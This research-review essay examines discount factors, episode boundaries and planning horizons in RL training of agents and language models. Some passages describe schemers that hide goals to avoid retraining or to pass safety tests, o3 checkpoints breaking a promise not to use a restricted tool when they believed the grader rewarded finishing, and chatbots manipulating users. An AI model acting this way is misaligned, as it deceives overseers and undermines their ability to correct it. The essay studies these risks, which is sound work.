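This is why Hubinger and Xu aim for myopic cognition and don't think myopic training is enough to guarantee it. They also admit that nobody has a precise definition of myopic cognition. One is hard to find because, as the button problem shows, an agent that cares only about the present episode can still act exactly like one that plans ahead.

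Redwood Research's more recent *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes a similar distinction among the motives that training can favour. It describes three kinds that can fit training equally well and look the same during it. An agent may want its behaviour to be selected, or want something close to that, such as reward. It may be a schemer, which wants something else that being selected would help it get. Or it may have a mixture of other motives that together happen to score well.

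### The edge of the episode

Even an agent that wants reward has to learn how far its interest in reward should extend, and γ doesn't set that limit. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) wanted to train a question-answering system that cared only about its accuracy in the current episode. Evan Hubinger pointed out in the comments that a discount factor applies only between steps within an episode. There is no discount factor between episodes, because training doesn't count reward past the end of the episode.

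Suppose a designer trains an agent with γ = 0.99 in episodes of fifty steps. At step 50, the training objective gives the next step no weight, but the agent may have learned to give the next step a weight of 0.99 even when it falls in a new episode. If pressing a button at step 50 gave +1 immediately and −10 at the start of the next episode, this agent would value pressing it at 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 and would not press it. If nothing in training carries over from one episode to the next, this agent will behave identically during training to one that gives no weight to later episodes.

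Hubinger thought that an agent would naturally keep applying its discount past the end of an episode, especially in the real world, where the effects of its actions continue afterward. Dai doubted that this would survive training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters to improve its results. Some of those parameters would probably control how far ahead the agent looks. If looking past the current episode made the agent's results in that episode worse, training would keep adjusting those parameters until the agent stopped doing so.

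The bus example suggests that Dai is right when an agent's concern for later episodes never lowers its reward in training, since that concern can then survive. In the last of fifty periods, a manager who ignores the episode's end replaces a worn engine and loses 0.5 instead of keeping it and gaining 0.2. That lowers the episode's reward by 0.7, so training can correct it. If the engine were always new in the last period, the manager would keep it anyway and training would have nothing to correct.

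Dai also asked why the designer shouldn't set the per-step factor to zero, so that the agent has no concern for the future to carry over. This would remove the problem Hubinger described, but the agent would need something like MONA's approval to do tasks that take many steps. Dai added that an agent can fail to learn the intended goal in so many ways that it may be better to solve that problem in general than to block each failure separately.

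Another commenter, Ofer, proposed a learning algorithm that leaves a model unchanged if it succeeds in an episode and otherwise scrambles all its parameters. Over a long enough run, any model that lasts will keep succeeding, including by arranging for its own later success. Paul Christiano replied that this algorithm isn't really episodic, since it selects for total performance across episodes. He said most algorithms in use were known to optimise the reward in each episode, at least roughly. Ofer later accepted that his argument didn't apply to common methods, though he thought it might apply to evolutionary ones.

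### Will episodes interact in practice?

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a 2026 post, applies the same test to language models. It argues that current training rarely lets one episode affect another, so a model that wants reward in later episodes might keep that goal without having to hide it.

That could change if developers train models to work together. When several copies of a model work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that does its part less well in order to help the others earns less reward. Developers can also train a model to report whether it cheated in an earlier episode. A model that lies to keep the cheat available for later use loses reward for the report. Training would then work against concern for other episodes, much as REINFORCE worked against cooperation.

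It could also teach the model to hide that concern. A model that knows why it loses reward might behave in the way training rewards so that training doesn't change its goal. Among models that pursue reward for its own sake, the post's tentative estimate is a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care about later ones and protect that goal, and 20% that they care about later ones without protecting it. These are one researcher's judgements, and they apply only if models pursue reward. Apollo Research has begun to measure whether they do, in work mentioned in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*.

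Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that a model that cares only about its current reward takes so little to satisfy that people or other AIs could manipulate it, perhaps by offering incentives from outside the company that runs it.

### Other ways to acquire a longer goal

An agent may also learn a long-term goal because it is simpler. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model that tries to "get as many coins as possible" can earn the same reward as one that tries to "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes", and it doesn't need to represent a deadline. This is plausible when the deadline never affects the best action. When it does, as with the bus in its last period, a model with the simpler goal earns less reward and Dai's argument applies.

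Feedback based on predictions about the future can also produce an agent that acts for later episodes. Carlsmith thinks that if a company rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profit, the model that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. Ngo's objection to myopic training is similar. But a model could instead learn what the overseer approves of without adopting the overseer's aims. The MONA experiments were too simple to show which is more likely in a capable model.

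Hubinger argues that caring about future episodes can help an agent earn more reward in the current one. Suppose a programming model wants to write short programs, but training rewards correct ones. If the model cares only about the current episode, it writes programs too short to work and loses reward. If it also cares about the short programs it could write in later episodes, it has a reason to write correct ones now, so that training doesn't change its goal. Lengthening the model's horizon would then raise its reward immediately, so even perfectly myopic training could favour the change. The argument assumes that the model understands its training. It also assumes that training can lengthen the model's horizon more easily than it can correct its goal, for which there is little evidence.

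Selection among agents has the best experimental support of these routes, although the experiments were small. People also select among agents when they try many training methods and keep the models they like. Carlsmith thinks this pressure is usually much weaker than gradient descent. Picking the best of 1,000 models is only about as selective as halving the set ten times, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter at every step. But the 2026 post points out that developers also discard models that fail safety tests. A model that cares about later episodes has a reason to pass these tests so that it will be deployed, which a model that cares only about its current episode lacks.

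## Language models trained on whole episodes without discounting

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, write code and operate software tools. They usually set γ to 1, so a reward at the end of an episode counts in full for every step before it. Within an episode, the training objective therefore has no time preference, and its horizon extends to the last step. It gives no weight to anything after the episode, although a model may still learn goals that extend beyond it, as the previous section explained.

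A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values during this kind of training, sets out the usual decision problem. The state is all the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model gets a reward only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

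The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and that researchers rarely try other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also describes this as common practice. Discounting isn't needed to keep the sum of rewards finite, because every answer has a maximum length. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) adds that setting γ to 1 avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones. These sources cover published methods and common training software, and companies may use other settings for their most capable models.

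### Tokens, turns and tool calls

With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away would count for about 0.005% of its value. A model that chose the right method at the start of a long proof would get almost no credit for it. If the same work took 20 turns and the designer discounted by 0.999 per turn, the reward would still count for 98% of its value at the start. So we can't interpret a language model's discount factor without knowing what counts as a step.

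Agents that use tools are often trained without discounting too. In *EPO* (2025), an agent carries out household tasks or science experiments in text-based simulations. It gets a reward of 1 or 0 after its last turn, and γ is 1 across turns.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides an interaction into turns, each a tool call or a final response, and each turn into tokens. In the standard method it uses as a baseline, credit decays with each token the model writes but not with text returned by a tool. If the agent starts a program that runs for a day, the wait adds no steps, so the number of steps depends on how much the model writes rather than how much time passes.

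This fading can happen even at γ = 1 because of λ, the second parameter in Schulman and colleagues' method, which controls how much the learner relies on observed rewards rather than its own value estimates. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) trains with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. At that λ, a reward 200 tokens away directly contributes only about 0.00004 of its value, slightly less than would remain after 10,000 tokens with γ = 0.999.

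A low λ doesn't make the learner impatient, though. *TPPO* (2026) analyzes the extreme case of λ = 0, where a token's credit is the change it makes to the estimated value of the text. If γ is 1 and only a correct answer is rewarded, that value is the estimated chance of answering correctly. A choice of method that raises the estimated chance from 40% to 60% receives a credit of 0.2 immediately, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens away. Later consequences affect learning through the value estimates, as they do through the overseer's approval in MONA.

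This works only if the value estimates are good. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that if the learner also uses a λ below 1 to learn those estimates, the final reward fades to almost nothing before it reaches the early tokens of a long answer. It recommends learning the estimates with λ = 1, and *TPPO* sets both γ and λ to 1 in its main experiments. A λ below 1 can therefore make a learner short-sighted, but better value estimates would correct the problem.

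### Discounting as a price on tokens

With γ = 1, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 200, although the longer one takes more computing and keeps the user waiting. Other parts of training can still favour short answers. For example, developers often penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* notes that this penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer, and uses an extra reward for exploration to compensate.

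Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted shorter answers and used a discount to get them. They trained four language models on maths problems with this score:

score = γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + reward for correct formatting

K is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates. When (1 − γ)K is small, γᴷ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)K, so each reasoning token reduces the discounted reward for a correct answer by about 1 − γ of its full value. At γ = 0.9999, that is a reduction of about 0.0001 per token, or about a tenth of the reward for 1,000 tokens.

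Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions correctly with 200 tokens of reasoning, or 90% with 1,000 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, the longer reasoning is worth 0.81 and the shorter 0.78, so the model should reason for longer. At γ = 0.999, the longer reasoning is worth 0.33 and the shorter 0.65, so the model should give up some accuracy to be brief. The two are worth the same at a γ of about 0.99985.

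Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists if the model has finitely many policies to choose from. For any γ between the threshold and 1, the best policy gets as many answers right as possible and, among policies that do so, uses the fewest tokens on its correct answers. The result extends Blackwell's theorem to models that can't represent every policy. So a model can shorten its answers up to a point without losing accuracy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

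The researchers lowered γ as far as they could without reducing accuracy during training. They also limited how much the model could change between updates, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. The table gives results for grade-school maths (GSM8K) and harder problems.

| Model and test | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount |
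|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 554 | 318 | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 1,060 | 708 | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 522 | 437 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 798 | 684 | 35.1% | 34.8% |

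Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. On two competition tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, the larger models' answers shrank by 21% to 37% and their accuracy rose, by 10 points in one case. Those tests are small, so the accuracy gains may be partly luck.

For each model, Ayoub and colleagues reported the discount that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The results are therefore good evidence that some discount is harmless for these models, but not that every discount is. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

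### Is a price a time preference?

Neither reading of γ fits this discount well. An impatient agent would also discount the tokens of the final answer, since each takes as long to write as a reasoning token. Ayoub and colleagues did not discount those tokens because discounting the whole response slightly reduced accuracy. Under that discount, the model sometimes dropped formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

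The discount doesn't represent a planning horizon either. A model that could predict with certainty that both a 200-token and a 2,000-token solution would succeed would still choose the shorter one. Better foresight wouldn't change that choice, but if computing were free and instant, the designers would have no reason to use a discount. The discount is best understood as a penalty for using tokens, and it is part of the goal because the designers want shorter answers. The 2025 review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* likewise describes γ as setting how much a language model prefers concise responses.

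The discount and a small fixed penalty per token, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as equivalent, differ when the model may fail. Under the discount, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, while the penalty makes a long wrong answer score lower than a short one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem with 1,000 tokens, and no chance if it answers at once. With γ = 0.9999, trying is worth about 0.045, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so it should answer at once.

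A discount per turn can also make an agent more efficient. In *GEM* (2025), a model tries to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. At γ = 1, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on earns as much as an efficient search if the model finds the number before it runs out of turns. At γ = 0.9, finding it on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and on the twentieth 0.14. In the experiment, lower discount factors reduced the number of guesses and moved the model towards binary search, which halves the range each time and never needs more than six.

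*GEM* warns that this incentive doesn't work with GRPO, a popular training method that scores several answers to the same question against one another and usually gives every token in an answer the same credit. Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO, but they applied the discount to the score for each whole answer before comparing the answers.

Discounting at each token can change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a separate γ for each type of reward. A low γ worked best for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated words. With a low γ for the correctness reward, however, the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't soon lead to a correct answer, and setting γ too low hurt performance. This behavior looks like impatience, but it may also be a failure of learning, since the first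 steps of a slow but sound approach got little credit for the eventual success.

### Choosing between money now and money later

Researchers can measure how a model weighs delays of months by asking it to choose between amounts of money. *Utility Engineering* offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount were $1,500 for a delay of a year, the model's weight on money a year away would be two thirds. The weights for all the delays form a discount curve.

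These curves were closer to hyperbolic in larger models. But the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve, so it doesn't show that language models in general have stable time preferences.

*Utility Engineering* infers from the slow fall of hyperbolic curves at long delays that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But that weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of 1/61, or less than 2%, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month gives it 55%.

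An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), measured how steeply language models discount by fitting hyperbolic curves to their choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted more steeply than people do. The two studies are compatible, since a curve can be both hyperbolic and steep, but both tested models that are now old.

Neither study isolates time preference in the narrow sense. Someone who can earn 5% interest should take $1,000 now over $1,200 in five years even if they are perfectly patient, because the $1,000 would grow to $1,276. *LLM economicus?* acknowledges that no single discount rate for money is correct, because the right rate depends on conditions such as interest rates.

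We also can't infer the γ used in training from these choices. A question about money five years away takes about as many tokens to answer as a question about money next week. The delay exists only in the question, so a model trained with γ = 1 can prefer the immediate $1,000 without contradiction.

### Traps at the first step

A model that gives later rewards full weight may still fail to foresee them. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested planning on questions that require following several links through a database of facts. The database always contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see the possible moves and get scores for them. The researchers added traps, first moves that look best immediately but lead to bad parts of the database.

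They compared four ways of choosing moves. The single-step agent took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths but still ranked them by the scores of the moves so far. A lookahead agent simulated a short way ahead before choosing. Their method, FLARE, searched a tree of continuations, three moves deep by default, and used the results to revise its estimate of the first move. It then made only that move before planning again.

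| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error | Average accuracy on CWQ, the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search took the traps even more often than the single-step agent, so considering more paths doesn't help if the scores ignore what comes later. When the researchers forced every method to make the right first move, they all performed equally well, and when the researchers forced them into the trap, they all failed. The single-step agent barely improved with more computation, while FLARE kept improving.

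This is short-sightedness rather than impatience, because no one discounted the value of a correct answer and the same language model did better once a search procedure made it evaluate consequences. More computation can extend how far ahead such an agent usefully plans, as with the tree search that Jiang and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. But the experiment made the single-step agent choose by immediate scores, so the 55.6% reflects that procedure more than what a language model does when it reasons freely. The models tested, versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are also old.

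Their theorem has a similar limit. An agent that chooses by step-wise scores can do arbitrarily badly, but the proof constructs a world in which those scores are misleading. If the scores already include later consequences, as in MONA with accurate approval, choosing the highest-scoring action at each step is the best long-term plan.

Training can supply some of this foresight. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks that *EPO* also used, a simple prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. So a trained model doesn't necessarily have a short planning horizon just because it doesn't search explicitly.

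### Do models pursue reward at all?

The γ used in training describes a model's own preferences only if the model pursues the reward. A model could instead have learned to aim at correct solutions whether or not anyone scores them. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader, the system that scores their answers, rewards correct solutions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

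They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards programming style A and users who prefer style B. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses style A more often than the second, the model is following what it thinks the grader rewards. If the model were following the users, the second copy would use style A more often. They use documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

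The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to increase capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their tendency to side with other authorities when the grader wasn't involved changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or the two with these preferences swapped.

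| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a similar pattern in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports. The team also checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

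This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. But the o3 versions aren't the released product, and the effect may be larger or smaller in models with safety training.

The method doesn't measure how far into the future the model's interest in reward extends. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count two kinds of model as reward-seeking. One seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and the other seeks it to protect a later aim, for example by avoiding changes to its goals. Both would break the promise when they believe the grader rewards finishing. Only the second has a reason to stop seeking approval once the grader has no influence over its future. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the consequences of a good score.

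### Measures that can't stand in for one another

A model's training discount, its choices about money and its planning depth all concern the future, but researchers measure them in different units. A fourth measure, the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR, is easy to confuse with them. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

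| Measure | Unit | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training discount factor | Tokens or turns | How much later rewards count in training |
| Stated time preference | Months or years in a question | How the model answers hypothetical choices |
| Planning depth | Future actions considered | How far ahead consequences enter a choice |
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | How long a task the model can complete |

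A long METR time horizon doesn't show that a model values or foresees the distant future. A task may take a person eight hours because it consists of hundreds of small corrections, and the model can make each one without thinking about the rest. The model may also finish the task in much less than eight hours. Conversely, a person might need only a few minutes for a puzzle that requires thinking five moves ahead.

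The other measures are just as independent of one another. A model might choose the larger, later sum in every question about money and still fall into the traps that Wang and colleagues built, because it doesn't foresee where they lead, while a model with excellent foresight might take the $1,000 now. Good planning shows that a model can take later consequences into account, but not which consequences it wants.

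Reward-seeking can interfere with the other measurements. A reward-seeking model may choose the later sum of money because it thinks graders favour patient answers. Its answers would then reflect its beliefs about graders, and could change if those beliefs did. A failure to plan can also hide reward-seeking, since a model that doesn't see how to get a higher score can't act to get it.

### Feedback that ends with the conversation

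Training can neglect the future even when γ is 1, because people often give feedback before the most important effects appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, makes this argument about chatbots, which developers commonly train on ratings of conversations and on people's choices between two responses. The paper uses the term "alignment myopia" for relying on such signals and paying too little attention to long-term welfare.

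A student may give a high rating to a chatbot that does their homework, even though they would have learned more by doing it themselves. A lonely person may prefer a companion that always agrees with them and gradually find human relationships harder. Denton and colleagues review research on these and other effects, including a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive when they began using AI but gradually lost expertise.

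They don't claim that training on immediate satisfaction is the only cause of such harms, and they also review evidence of benefits. Well-designed tutoring systems can improve learning, and practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one. The evidence supports their claim that a satisfied user isn't necessarily better off. It shows less clearly how much of the harm comes from the training signal, since people might also lose skills by relying on a chatbot that wasn't trained to please them.

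Raising γ can't solve this problem, because it is already 1 and the later harm never enters the reward. Developers could lengthen the episode and reward a chatbot for how its users are doing a year later. But the chatbot could earn more reward by changing its users in ways that make them look better off, much as the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulation changed its readers. It would also have a reason to keep its influence over them throughout the year.

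A developer could instead ask raters whether a response is likely to be good for the user in the long run. This resembles MONA's approval, since training would still score each response without waiting for its effects. The raters would have to predict those effects, and researchers have only recently begun to measure some of them, such as the slow loss of a skill.
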